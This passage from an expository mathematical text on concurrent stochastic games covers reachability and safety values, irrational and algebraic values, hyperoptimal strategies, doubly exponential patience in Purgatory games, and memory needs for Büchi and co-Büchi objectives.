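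For reachability, the value is the least solution. Let $x$ be any solution with numbers between 0 and 1, and let player 2 always use an optimal distribution for the matrix game built from $x$. Then, whatever player 1 does, the expectation of $x$ at the next state is at most $x$ at the current state, so after $n$ rounds from a starting state $s$ it is at most $x(s)$. Since $x$ is 1 on the target and never negative, the probability that the play has reached the target by round $n$ is also at most $x(s)$. This holds for every $n$, so the value at $s$ is at most $x(s)$. The value is itself a solution, so it is the least one.

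For safety, the value is the greatest solution with $v=0$ outside the safe set, because a play that stays in the set forever is a win.

### Skirmish: a value that no strategy attains

In Skirmish with target *home*, the value is 1 at *home* and 0 at *wet*. Let $v$ be the value at *hide*. The matrix game there is:

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides | $v$ | 1 |
| Player 1 runs | 1 | 0 |

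If player 1 runs with probability $x$, the expected value of the next state is $(1-x)v+x$ when player 2 waits and $1-x$ when player 2 throws. The two are equal when $x=(1-v)/(2-v)$, and both are then $1/(2-v)$. The local equation is therefore

$$v=\frac{1}{2-v},\qquad\text{or}\qquad (v-1)^2=0,$$

and its only solution is $v=1$.

At $v=1$, the formula for $x$ gives 0, so the only optimal choice in the matrix game is to hide. But if player 1 hides in every round, player 2 can wait in every round, and player 1 never gets home. Like waiting in the coin example, hiding preserves the value of the current state but does not lead to a win. Player 1 could choose the coin in that example without reducing the value, whereas running with any positive probability lowers the chance of winning below 1 if player 2 throws. Player 1 therefore has no optimal strategy.

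### A small game with an irrational value

Suppose player 1 throws a snowball at one of two windows and player 2 stands behind one of them. If player 1 picks the wrong window, player 2 escapes for good. A throw at the open left window hits player 2 if he is there. The right window has a loose shutter that stops half of the throws, and after a stopped throw they play again.

| | Player 2 stands left | Player 2 stands right |
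|---|---|---|
| Player 1 throws left | hit | escape |
| Player 1 throws right | escape | hit with probability 1/2, otherwise play again |

If $v$ is player 1's probability of eventually hitting player 2, the entries of the matrix game are 1, 0, 0 and $\frac12+\frac12v=(1+v)/2$. When player 1 throws left with probability $x$, the expected payoff is $x$ if player 2 stands left and $(1-x)(1+v)/2$ if player 2 stands right. Setting these equal gives $x=(1+v)/(3+v)$. The local equation is therefore

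$$v=\frac{1+v}{3+v},\qquad\text{or}\qquad v^2+2v-1=0.$$

The only solution between 0 and 1 is $v=\sqrt2-1$, about 0.414. Since $x$ equals $v$ here, player 1 should throw left with this probability in every round.

Player 2 has a deterministic memoryless best reply to this strategy, so we only have to check two replies:

- If player 2 always stands left, the first throw decides the game, and player 1 wins with probability $\sqrt2-1$.
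- If player 2 always stands right, each round ends in a hit with probability $(1-x)/2\approx0.293$, in an escape with probability $x\approx0.414$, and in another round otherwise. Player 1 eventually wins with probability $0.293/(0.293+0.414)\approx0.414$. The exact fraction is $(1-x)/(1+x)$, which is again $\sqrt2-1$.

The table is symmetric, so player 2 can hold player 1 to the same number by standing left with probability $\sqrt2-1$. Both players therefore have an optimal strategy, but neither can play optimally with rational probabilities. If player 1 throws left more often than is optimal, player 2 does better by standing right, and if player 1 throws left less often, player 2 does better by standing left. Rational probabilities can come close, since throwing left with probability 5/12 guarantees a win with probability 7/17, which is less than 0.003 below the value. De Alfaro, Henzinger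 and Chatterjee (2008), in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games*, note that optimal strategies for safety may need irrational probabilities, so an algorithm that produces only rational ones may never reach an optimal strategy.

If a throw at the right window gets through the shutter with probability $r$, the same calculation gives the value $v=\sqrt r/(1+\sqrt r)$. This is 1/3 for $r=1/4$ and about 1/1,000 for $r=10^{-6}$.

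### Safety: a memoryless optimal strategy always exists

In a reachability game, player 2 has a safety objective, and the argument for the least solution also gives this player an optimal strategy. If we set $x = v$ in that argument, player 2 plays a fixed optimal distribution for $M_s$ at each state $s$, and player 1 reaches the target from $s$ with probability at most $v(s)$. A player with a safety objective therefore always has a memoryless optimal strategy. Asadi and Chatterjee credit this result to papers from 1971 and 1976.

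Chatterjee and colleagues prove this by fixing the safety player's strategy, which leaves a Markov decision process for the opponent. A minimising linear program gives the opponent's best probability of reaching the target in this process. The numbers $v(s)$ satisfy all the program's constraints, so the opponent cannot reach the target from $s$ with probability greater than $v(s)$.

### Reachability: as close to the value as desired

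Player 1 can try the same approach and use an optimal distribution for $M_s$ at every state. The expected value of the current state then never falls below the value at the start. But the play may still never reach the target, because it may remain forever at high-value states outside it. This happens in Skirmish when player 1 always hides.

Chatterjee and colleagues call a strategy of player 1 proper if, whatever player 2 does, the play reaches either the target or a state of value 0 with probability 1. A proper strategy that uses only optimal distributions for the matrix games is optimal, because all of the expected value ends up in the target. In the game with the shutter, every strategy is proper because the game ends with probability 1. Each round ends the game with certainty if player 2 stands left and with probability at least 1/2 if player 2 stands right.

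Even when no optimal strategy exists, player 1 has a memoryless $\varepsilon$-optimal strategy for every $\varepsilon>0$. Everett proved this in 1957 by induction on the number of states. A proof by discounting shows more directly where the strategy comes from. Let a play that reaches the target after $k$ rounds be worth $\alpha^k$ instead of 1, for some $\alpha$ just below 1. The local equation outside the target becomes

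$$v_\alpha(s)=\alpha\cdot\mathrm{val}(M_s),$$

where the entries of $M_s$ now use $v_\alpha$. Player 1 again chooses an optimal distribution for the matrix game at each state. This time, delay does no harm to the argument, because whatever the play has not turned into a win after $n$ rounds is worth at most $\alpha^n$, which tends to 0. The strategy therefore guarantees $v_\alpha(s)$ in the discounted game. Since no win is worth more than 1 there, it reaches the target in the original game with probability at least $v_\alpha(s)$.

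We still need to show that $v_\alpha(s)$ tends to $v(s)$ as $\alpha$ tends to 1. The highest probability of reaching the target within $n$ rounds that player 1 can guarantee tends to $v(s)$ as $n$ grows, because its limit solves the local equation and $v$ is the least solution. So for any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an $n$ for which player 1 can guarantee reaching the target within $n$ rounds with probability at least $v(s)-\varepsilon$. The same strategy guarantees at least $\alpha^n(v(s)-\varepsilon)$ in the discounted game, and this bound tends to $v(s)-\varepsilon$ as $\alpha$ tends to 1.

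In Skirmish, the discounted equation is $v_\alpha=\alpha/(2-v_\alpha)$, so $v_\alpha=1-\sqrt{1-\alpha}$. For $\alpha=0.99$, $v_\alpha$ is 0.9 and player 1 runs with probability $(1-0.9)/(2-0.9)=1/11$. With this strategy, player 1 gets home in the original game with probability at least 10/11.

Chatterjee and colleagues give another proof that avoids discounting. They compute $u_k(s)$, the best probability of reaching the target from state $s$ within $k$ rounds, for a large $k$. To avoid counting rounds, player 1 always uses, at each state $s$, the distribution that was optimal in the step at which $u_k(s)$ last increased. Whatever player 2 does, the play has a positive chance of moving to a state with a higher $u_k$, or to one whose $u_k$ is the same but stopped increasing earlier. Because there are finitely many states, the play cannot go on like this forever without reaching the target,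 so the strategy is proper. In the coin example, tossing the coin raises $u_k$ to 1/2. Waiting becomes equally good only in the next step, when $u_k$ no longer increases, so player 1 tosses the coin.

### Which numbers can be values?

If all the transition probabilities are rational, every value is an algebraic number, meaning a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients, because we can write the local equations as conditions on such polynomials. Conversely, every algebraic number in the range of possible payoffs is the value of some game with rational transition probabilities. This is true even if we allow only absorbing games, which have just one state the play can leave. Each way of leaving that state ends the game with a fixed rational payoff.

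Oliu-Barton (2023), in *Absorbing games with irrational values*, constructed an absorbing game with value $\sqrt k$ for every positive integer $k$, and conjectured that every algebraic number is the value of some absorbing game. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers*, proved this for all real algebraic numbers. They also showed that a real algebraic number of degree $m$ is the value of a game in which each player has $m$ actions, and that no absorbing game with fewer actions per player has that value. The degree of an algebraic number is the smallest degree of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients that has the number as a root.

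The proof begins with a rearrangement of the local equation. Suppose actions $i$ and $j$ end the game with probability $q_{ij}>0$ and payoff $w_{ij}$, and otherwise lead to another round. The value $z$ then satisfies $z=\mathrm{val}\big(q_{ij}w_{ij}+(1-q_{ij})z\big)$. Subtracting $z$ from every entry of a matrix game lowers its value by $z$, so

$$\mathrm{val}\big(q_{ij}(w_{ij}-z)\big)=0.$$

To show that some number is the value, it is enough to find a distribution for each player that makes the expected payoff of this matrix game 0 whatever the other player does. In Oliu-Barton's game for $\sqrt k$, the game ends with payoff $k$ if both players pick the second action and with payoff 1 if they pick different actions. If both pick the first, it ends with payoff $k$ with probability $1/k$ and continues otherwise. At $z=\sqrt k$, the matrix is

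$$(\sqrt k-1)\begin{pmatrix}1/\sqrt k&-1\\-1&\sqrt k\end{pmatrix}.$$

If player 1 picks the first action $\sqrt k$ times as often as the second, both columns average 0. Player 2 can do the same with the rows.

For other numbers, Asadi and Chatterjee obtain the matrices from multiplication. Multiplying $a+b\sqrt2$, where $a$ and $b$ are rational, by $\sqrt2$ turns the coordinates $(a,b)$ into $(2b,a)$. This map is linear, with a rational matrix that has $\sqrt2$ as an eigenvalue. Multiplication by a number of degree $m$ similarly gives a rational $m\times m$ matrix. The main difficulty is to choose coordinates in which the left and right eigenvectors have only positive entries, so that rescaling them gives a probability distribution for each player.

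For a number strictly between 0 and 1, the construction can use only payoffs in that range. Ending the game with payoff $w$ is then equivalent to reaching the target with probability $w$ and losing otherwise. Every algebraic number strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore the value of a reachability game with a single undecided state.

The chance moves matter in such small games. Oliu-Barton proved that an absorbing game with rational payoffs has a rational value if all transitions are deterministic and one of the players has fewer than three actions. When both players have three actions, the value can be irrational. One of Oliu-Barton's examples has only the payoffs 0, 1 and 2, and its value is the real root of $z^3-5z^2+10z-7$, about 1.43. In the game with the shutter, we can still replace the coin with a round of simultaneous choices, but this adds a state.

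The value of a game can be irrational, so an algorithm cannot always output it as a fraction. It can instead approximate the value or compare it with a given threshold.

### Guaranteeing more than the value

The value of Skirmish for player 2 is 0, but player 2's spoiling strategy achieves strictly more than this value against every strategy of player 1. Such a strategy is called hyperoptimal. Asadi, Brice and Henzinger study hyperoptimal strategies in general in *Beyond Optimality*.

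In their version for Skirmish, player 2 throws in round $n=0,1,2,\dots$ with probability $2^{-n-2}$. If player 1 never runs, the probability that player 2 never throws is about 0.578. This probability is exactly 1/2 if player 2 instead uses the secret coin, which decides before the game whether player 2 never throws or throws with probability 1/2 in every round.

The version with the coin is easier to analyse. Player 1 can get home with probability 1 against an opponent who never throws only by eventually running, and against one who throws half of the time only by always hiding, so no single strategy achieves probability 1 against both. The longer player 1 waits without seeing a throw, the safer it becomes to run, but a small risk always remains.

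As in Skirmish, a hyperoptimal strategy always needs infinite memory if the player chooses afresh in every round. This is because the opponent has a best reply to any finite-memory strategy, and that reply limits the player to at most the value.

If one player has an optimal strategy, the other cannot have a hyperoptimal one, because the optimal strategy never concedes more than the value. In a reachability game, player 2 always has an optimal strategy, so player 1 never has a hyperoptimal one. The converse is false, since a player can lack a hyperoptimal strategy even when the opponent has no optimal one. Asadi, Brice and Henzinger show this with a version of the snowball game in which the snowballs are explosive. A throw at a hiding player ends the game with payoff 1/2 for player 1 instead of 1. All other outcomes stay the same, and the value falls to 1/2.

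Player 1 still has no optimal strategy. If player 1 never runs, player 2 never throws and player 1 gets 0. Otherwise, player 2 waits for the first round in which player 1 runs with some probability $p>0$, and throws in that round. Player 1 then gets $(1-p)/2$, which is less than 1/2.

But player 2 has no hyperoptimal strategy either. If player 2 throws with probability above 1/2 in every round while the game continues, player 1 can always hide. A throw then eventually comes with probability 1, so player 1 gets 1/2. If player 2 throws with probability at most 1/2 in some round, player 1 can hide until that round and then run. Player 1 gets 1/2 if a throw comes earlier, and at least 1/2 on average otherwise. In both cases, player 1 gets at least the value.

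For absorbing games, Asadi, Brice and Henzinger characterise when player 2 has a hyperoptimal strategy. Their condition for games where player 1's value is positive, as in both snowball games, uses player 1's critical actions. An action is critical if every optimal memoryless strategy of player 2 gets only its guarantee against that action in the local equation. Player 2 has a hyperoptimal strategy exactly when some optimal memoryless strategy keeps the game going forever as long as player 1 uses only critical actions. In both snowball games, hiding is critical and running is not. In the original Skirmish, always waiting is optimal for player 2 and keeps the game going against a player who hides, so player 2 has a hyperoptimal strategy. With explosive snowballs, player 2 must throw at least half of the time to play optimally, and the first throw ends the game, so player 2 has no hyperoptimal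 strategy.

When the condition holds, player 2 can toss a secret coin to choose between the strategy that keeps the game going and an optimal memoryless strategy that uses as many actions as possible. To achieve the value against this mixture, player 1 would have to achieve it against both strategies. Achieving it against the memoryless strategy requires player 1 to use only critical actions, but then the other strategy keeps the game going forever and player 1 gets nothing.

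Such mixtures also suffice in safety games with any number of states, and more generally in games where the player who wants a hyperoptimal strategy can never receive a positive payoff. Before the game, the player secretly tosses a separate coin for each state to choose which of two distributions to use there throughout the play. It is still open whether this works in games with several states and both positive and negative payoffs. A play that never ends has payoff 0 in these games, so a player may want to prolong the game at a state with negative value and end it at a state with positive value.

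## How small do the probabilities have to be?

Player 1 can always use a memoryless strategy to get arbitrarily close to the value of a reachability game, but that strategy may need extremely small probabilities. The patience of a memoryless strategy, a measure that goes back to Everett, is 1 divided by the smallest non-zero probability it uses. A deterministic strategy has patience 1, and a strategy that tosses a fair coin at every state has patience 2.

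In Skirmish, running with probability $p>0$ in every round guarantees getting home with probability $1-p$ and no more. A guarantee of $1-\varepsilon$ therefore requires $p\le\varepsilon$, so the patience must be at least $1/\varepsilon$. Winning 99% of the time takes patience 100, which is manageable, but longer games require much more.

### Purgatory

Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen (2009), in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, link $n$ copies of Skirmish in a row. At each of the states $1,\dots,n$, the players have the usual two actions:

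| At state $i$ | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides | back to state 1 | on to state $i+1$ |
| Player 1 runs | on to state $i+1$ | *wet* |

State $n+1$ is *home*. The game is called Purgatory, and with $n=1$ it is Skirmish. In the accompanying story, Dante climbs from terrace to terrace by guessing whether Lucifer has hidden a coin heads up or tails up. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace, and if he wrongly guesses tails, he never reaches Paradise. All $n$ states have value 1.

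Take two states, and let player 1 run with probability $p_1$ at state 1 and $p_2$ at state 2. Suppose this strategy fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ whatever player 2 does. Let player 2 always throw at state 1 and consider what can happen at state 2:

- If player 2 throws there too, player 1 gets home only by hiding twice, so player 1 fails with probability $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. This number is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.
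- If player 2 waits there, player 1 returns to state 1 with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ on each trip and starts again. The snowball hits with probability $p_1$ on each trip, so player 1 eventually fails with probability
$$\frac{p_1}{1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}\le\varepsilon.$$

The denominator is at most $\varepsilon$, so $p_1\le\varepsilon^2$. Player 1 can run only rarely at state 2, and so has to pass state 1 about $1/\varepsilon$ times before getting home. The risk on each passage must be small enough that the total risk over all of them stays small.

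With three states, we can treat the first two as a single stage. Let $d$ be the highest probability with which player 2 can keep player 1 from getting through it. The same calculation, with $d$ in place of $p_1$ and $p_3$ in place of $p_2$, gives $d\le\varepsilon^2$. Player 1 therefore has to play the two-state game with a tolerance of $\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which requires $p_1\le(\varepsilon^2)^2=\varepsilon^4$. Each further state squares the tolerance again, so in general

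$$p_1\le\varepsilon^{2^{\,n-1}},\qquad\text{and the patience is at least}\qquad(1/\varepsilon)^{2^{\,n-1}}.$$

This bound is doubly exponential in $n$, since the exponent grows exponentially. (The bound in the 2009 paper, $\left((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2\right)^{2^{n-2}}$ for $\varepsilon<1/2$, is slightly weaker.) Hansen and colleagues describe a strategy that attains the stronger bound exactly. The strategy runs with probability $\varepsilon^{2^{n-1}}$ at state 1 and with probability $a/(1+a)$ at each later state $i$, where $a=\varepsilon^{2^{n-i}}$. With three states and $\varepsilon=1/10$, these probabilities are 1/10,000, 1/101 and 1/11.

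With seven states, a player who wants to win 90% of the time must run at state 1 with probability at most $10^{-64}$. Accepting a lower chance of winning does not help much. Hansen and colleagues show that guaranteeing a win with probability $2^{-\ell}$ requires patience of at least $2^{2^{n-\ell-2}}$ if $1\le\ell<n-2$. With 20 states, guaranteeing even a 1/1,024 chance of winning requires patience of at least $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. A player who tosses a fair coin at every state can guarantee only about a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

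Games that require small probabilities also take long to win. Suppose every strategy that guarantees a win with probability $\delta$ uses some non-zero probability of at most $\mu$. Then no strategy can guarantee a win with probability $\delta+T\mu$ within $T$ rounds. If one did, player 1 could drop all actions with probability at most $\mu$. Within $T$ rounds, such actions contribute at most $T\mu$ to the chance of winning, so the remaining strategy would still guarantee $\delta$ without using any probability that small.

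The argument also applies to strategies that adapt to what the opponent has done, because Hansen and colleagues prove that these need tiny probabilities in Purgatory too. If Dante has seven terraces to climb, makes one guess a day and uses a strategy that guarantees him a 3/4 chance of Paradise, Lucifer can keep him in Purgatory for at least $2\cdot10^{25}$ years on average, whereas the universe is about $10^{10}$ years old. If Dante tosses a fair coin for each guess instead, he reaches Paradise within a week with probability at least 1/128.

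### More actions, and an upper bound

Adding actions also increases the patience. In a version with $m$ actions, both players pick a number from 1 to $m$ at each state. Player 1 moves on if the numbers are equal, loses after picking the higher number, and returns to state 1 after picking the lower one. With one state and three numbers, this is the game in which player 1 needed both $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$ to win limit-surely.

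With one undecided state, let $r_i$ be the probability that player 1 picks $i$ or higher. If player 2 always picks $i$, then in each round the game ends with probability $r_i$ and player 1 loses with probability $r_{i+1}$. So $r_{i+1}\le\varepsilon r_i$ for every $i<m$. Since $r_1=1$, player 1 picks $m$ with probability at most $\varepsilon^{m-1}$. A game with one undecided state can therefore require patience exponential in the number of actions.

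Each additional state raises the tolerance to the power $m$ instead of squaring it. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2010) shows that for a large number $N$ of states, the patience is at least $2^{m^{N/3}}$, even if player 1 wants to guarantee a win with probability only $4m^{-N/2}$. The paper uses these games to show that two standard algorithms for approximating values can be extremely slow.

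No reachability game needs more than doubly exponential patience. In a deterministic game with $N$ undecided states and at most $m$ actions per player at each state, patience $(1/\varepsilon)^{m^{O(N)}}$ is enough. The 2009 paper proves a bound of this kind by writing "these two strategies are $\varepsilon$-optimal" as a system of polynomial inequalities whose unknowns include the non-zero probabilities and their reciprocals. By a theorem of real algebraic geometry, if such a system has a solution, it has one in which no unknown is larger than a certain doubly exponential number. This also bounds the patience, which is the largest reciprocal.

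The two bounds have the same form but are far apart for particular games. In Purgatory with seven states, the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ is $2^6$, while the exponent in the general upper bound is more than $2^{800}$. Hansen and colleagues left open whether some other game with $n$ undecided states and two actions per player needs more patience than Purgatory.

### The safety player

Player 2 needs no patience in Purgatory. Every state from which player 1 can still win has value 1, so player 2 cannot guarantee any positive probability of stopping player 1, and every strategy of player 2 is optimal. In other reachability games, player 2 always has a memoryless optimal strategy. Both players likewise have one in discounted games, where exponential patience is enough for an $\varepsilon$-optimal strategy. One might therefore expect safety to be easier than reachability.

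Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015), in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, show that it is not. In their game, the Purgatory Duel, a fair coin decides before each attempt which player has to escape through a row of $n$ states while the other guards. An escapee who gets through wins the game, and one who runs into a throw loses it. If the escapee hides while the guard waits, the attempt ends and the coin is tossed again. If the attempts go on forever, player 2 wins.

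The two players' positions are almost symmetrical, and the value before the coin toss is 1/2, so we can work backwards from the end of the row. In the last state, advancing is worth 1 to the escapee, running into a throw is worth 0 and ending the attempt is worth 1/2. If the escapee runs with probability $x$, the expected payoff is $(1+x)/2$ against a guard who waits and $1-x$ against one who throws. These are equal at $x=1/3$, so the value of this state is 2/3.

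One state earlier, advancing is worth only 2/3. In general, if advancing is worth $\frac12+e$, the escapee should run with probability $2e/(1+4e)$, and the value of the current state is $\frac12+2e^2/(1+4e)$. The advantage over 1/2 is therefore roughly squared with each step away from the exit:

| States left to pass | Escapee's chance of winning | Probability of running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
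| 2 | 8/15 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 128/255 | 1/17 |
| 4 | 32,768/65,535 | 1/257 |

With $n$ states left, the probability of running is $1/(2^{2^{n-1}}+1)$. These are the only optimal probabilities, and player 2 has to use them when escaping.

Players who aim for slightly less than the value still need very small probabilities. Suppose player 2 never runs at some state of the escape row. Player 1 can then guard safely by waiting there, since player 2 never gets through, and can win with probability close to 1 by playing Purgatory patiently whenever it is player 1's turn to escape. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that for every $\varepsilon<1/3$, all memoryless $\varepsilon$-optimal strategies of either player in the Duel have doubly exponential patience.

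The game needs many states, $2n+3$, to reach this bound. The shorter version, *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Safety Games* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2017), also gives a game with only three states, two of which the play never leaves. Even in that game, both players need patience exponential in the number of actions. In a single matrix game, patience logarithmic in the number of actions is enough to get within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of the value.

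For the safety player, what matters besides the number of states is how many different values they have:

| Different values in the game | Patience of the reachability player | Patience of the safety player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | linear | 1 |
| 2 | doubly exponential | 1 |
| 3, or any larger fixed number | doubly exponential | exponential |
| unlimited | doubly exponential | doubly exponential |

If a game's states have only two distinct values, those values are 0 and 1. At value 1, the safety player has a deterministic strategy that wins surely, and at value 0, any strategy is optimal for that player. Purgatory also has only these two values, but its reachability player needs doubly exponential patience.

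### Why an algorithm cannot just write the strategy down

In a turn-based reachability game, an algorithm can guess a deterministic memoryless strategy and check it by solving the opponent's resulting Markov decision process. The guess is short because it names one action per state. In a concurrent game, the guess also has to include the probabilities of the actions.

In Purgatory with 40 states, whose transition function has 162 entries, player 1 must run at state 1 with probability at most $2^{-2^{39}}$ to win with probability 1/2. Writing this probability in ordinary binary, as a fraction or with digits after the point, takes at least $2^{39}$ digits, or about 69 gigabytes. Any algorithm that writes out near-optimal strategies this way, even as an intermediate step, therefore needs exponential space in the worst case.

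In 2004, Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński claimed that approximating the value was in NP and coNP, using strategies as certificates. Their proof contained an error, and Purgatory showed that repairing it would take an entirely different approach. The safety player's strategies still seemed like possible short certificates until the Purgatory Duel ruled them out too. Later work avoids the problem by storing the exponents of tiny probabilities instead of all their digits.

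For Purgatory, the limit-sure algorithm shows in polynomial time that all $n$ states have value 1, and it also gives the order in which the probabilities must shrink. However, the probabilities themselves are too long to write down.

### Which wins survive if precision is limited?

A real controller has limited precision and memory. Chatterjee asks which states of a parity game remain winning for player 1 under such limits, while player 2 may still use any strategy. He distinguishes several levels of precision. In each round, a uniform strategy assigns equal probabilities to some of the available actions and zero to the rest. A strategy has precision $b$ if all its probabilities are fractions with denominators of at most $b$, and finite precision if a single $b$ works for the whole strategy.

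The restrictions lead to only three different winning sets, which we can call $D$, $U$ and $L$:

| Player 1 may use | Almost-sure winning | Limit-sure winning |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic strategies, any memory | $D$ | $D$ |
| uniform strategies, any memory | $U$ | $U$ |
| one precision bound for every $\varepsilon$, any memory | $U$ | $U$ |
| a precision bound that may depend on $\varepsilon$, any memory | $U$ | $L$ |
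| any precision, finite memory | $U$ | $L$ |
| any strategy | can be larger than $U$ | can be larger than $L$ |

Memoryless strategies suffice for all three sets. (Chatterjee's original report of July 2011 did not yet separate the two kinds of precision bound.)

To prove that finite precision gives player 1 no more than uniform choices, we turn the game into a turn-based one. With precision $b$, player 1 has only finitely many distributions to choose from at each state. In the turn-based game, player 1 announces one of them and player 2 replies. In turn-based parity games with chance, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide, and player 1 needs only one choice per state, which here means one distribution. We can then make the non-zero probabilities in each distribution equal, because whether player 1 wins almost surely against every reply depends only on which transitions are possible.

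MatchBit and Skirmish show that the sets differ. In MatchBit, tossing a fair coin wins almost surely but no deterministic strategy does, so *play* is in $U$ but not in $D$. In Skirmish with the target *home*, *hide* is in $L$, but it is not in $U$ because no single bound on the denominators works for every $\varepsilon$.

The gap is widest in the version of Skirmish where the play returns from *wet* to *hide* and player 1 has to get home infinitely often but be hit only finitely often. An unrestricted player 1 wins with probability 1 by running less and less often, but with finite precision or finite memory, player 1 wins with probability 0 against the right reply. Either restriction keeps the non-zero probabilities of running above some fixed positive number. Player 2 can then throw whenever there is any chance that player 1 runs, and wait otherwise. If such chances keep coming, player 2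 hits player 1 infinitely often, and if they stop, player 1 stays at *hide* forever.

Chatterjee's formula for $U$ therefore removes the small risks that the unrestricted almost-sure computation allows in its inner sets. A chance of progress within such a set counts only if player 1 is certain to stay in the set. For $L$, Chatterjee combines this formula with the one for limit-sure reachability.

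His algorithms run in $O(n^{2d+3})$ time, a factor of $n$ more than the corrected algorithm for unrestricted limit-sure winning. For deterministic strategies, solving the sequential version of the game is enough, and its size is linear in that of the original game. Any algorithm for turn-based parity games with chance therefore also computes $D$.

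## How much memory does a player need?

A player in a reachability or safety game can always get arbitrarily close to the value without memory. This fails when the player has to reach the target infinitely often. The standard example is repeated Skirmish, where player 1 must get home infinitely often and the play returns from *home* to *hide*.

### Repeated Skirmish

Suppose player 1 runs with the same probability $p>0$ in every round and player 2 always throws. On each trip from *hide*, the snowball hits with probability $p$, and otherwise player 1 gets home and starts again. The chance of surviving $k$ trips is $(1-p)^k$, which tends to 0, so the snowball eventually hits with probability 1. With $p=1/1{,}000$, player 1 gets home 999 times on average before being hit. If player 1 never runs, player 2 can wait forever, and player 1 never gets home. Every memoryless strategy therefore guarantees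 a winning probability of only 0, although the value at *hide* is 1.

Chatterjee and colleagues give a strategy that wins with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. After $k$ visits to *home*, player 1 runs with probability

$$\varepsilon_k=1-(1-\varepsilon)^{1/2^{k+1}}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.19$, these probabilities start with 0.1, 0.051 and 0.026. Running with probability $\varepsilon_k$ in every round of a trip gets player 1 home with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_k$, whatever player 2 does. All the trips therefore succeed with probability at least

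$$\prod_{k\ge0}(1-\varepsilon_k)=\prod_{k\ge0}(1-\varepsilon)^{1/2^{k+1}}=(1-\varepsilon)^{\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\cdots}=1-\varepsilon.$$

Finite memory is not enough for player 1. It keeps every nonzero probability of running above some fixed positive number, as in the version of Skirmish where the play returns from *wet*. Player 2 therefore wins with probability 1 by throwing whenever player 1 might run and waiting otherwise.

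A clock, which tells player 1 the number of the current round, is an infinite memory of a very simple kind. It is not enough by itself either. Suppose player 1 runs in round $t$ with probability $p_t$, regardless of what has happened. If these probabilities have a finite sum, player 2 can throw until the remaining ones add up to less than 1/100, and then wait forever. Player 1 gets home again with probability below 1/100. If the sum is infinite, player 2 can keep throwing until a snowball hits. (With constant throwing, the play is at *hide* only in every second round. If the probabilities have an infinite sum only over the other rounds, player 2 first waits until the play is at *hide* in one of those.)

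A clock and one bit of memory are enough. Player 1 divides time into longer and longer blocks and uses the bit to record whether the current block has included a visit to *home*. In each round of block $i$, player 1 runs with a small probability $\eta_i$ until the visit happens, then hides until the block ends. The probability that the snowball hits player 1 during block $i$ is at most $\eta_i$, and so is the probability that the block passes without a visit, if it is long enough. If the $\eta_i$ add up to at most $\varepsilon/2$, the probability that every block includes a visit is at least $1-\varepsilon$. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) proves that a clock and one bit suffice for $\varepsilon$-optimal play in every Büchi game, even if player 2 can see the bit.

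### Why Büchi and co-Büchi differ

The memory a player needs also depends on whether the player wants to achieve the value exactly or only to come close. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2023), in *From Local To Global Optimality in Concurrent Parity Games*, collect the known results:

| Player 1's objective | Does an optimal strategy always exist? | Optimal strategies, where they exist | $\varepsilon$-optimal strategies |
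|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | yes | memoryless | memoryless |
| Reachability | no | memoryless | memoryless |
| Büchi | no | memoryless | infinite memory |
| co-Büchi | no | infinite memory | memoryless |
| Parity | no | infinite memory | infinite memory |

"Memoryless" means that a memoryless strategy suffices in every such game, and "infinite memory" that some games require it.

In a Büchi game, an $\varepsilon$-optimal strategy may have to take a small risk on each of infinitely many trips to the target states, and it then needs memory to keep the total risk small. An optimal strategy cannot give up any of the value. If player 1 can make progress without giving up value, she can use the same probabilities on every trip and needs no memory.

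In a co-Büchi game, player 1 wins if the play eventually stays in the target states forever. Taking a fixed small risk each round can be enough, because the attempts to get there eventually end and the total risk stays small. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger proved in 2006 that memoryless strategies can always get arbitrarily close to the value. But a player who wants the exact value cannot accept even a small loss, and fixed probabilities may then make the play leave the target states infinitely often.

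*Sub-game optimal strategies in concurrent games with prefix-independent objectives* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2023) gives an example of this, and the following game works the same way. Player 1 may visit *detour 1* and *detour 2* only finitely often. Both lead back to *choice*, and every other move away from *choice* ends the game.

| At *choice* | Player 2 picks $d$ | Player 2 picks $e$ | Player 2 picks $f$ |
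|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks $a$ | stay | *detour 2* | win with probability 1/2 |
| Player 1 picks $b$ | *detour 1* | win | win with probability 1/2 |
| Player 1 picks $c$ | win | win | lose |

Player 2 can keep player 1's probability of winning to at most 1/2 by picking $f$. Player 1 can get close to 1/2 without memory by picking $c$ with a small probability $\eta$ and each of $a$ and $b$ with probability $(1-\eta)/2$. The game then ends with probability 1, and player 1 does worst against $f$, winning with probability $(1-\eta)/2$.

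To guarantee exactly 1/2, player 1 cannot pick $c$ at the start, since player 2 may pick $f$. No fixed probabilities for choosing between $a$ and $b$ work either. If player 1 picks $b$ with positive probability, player 2 can pick $d$ forever and cause infinitely many visits to *detour 1*. If player 1 never picks $b$, player 2 can pick $e$ forever and cause infinitely many visits to *detour 2*.

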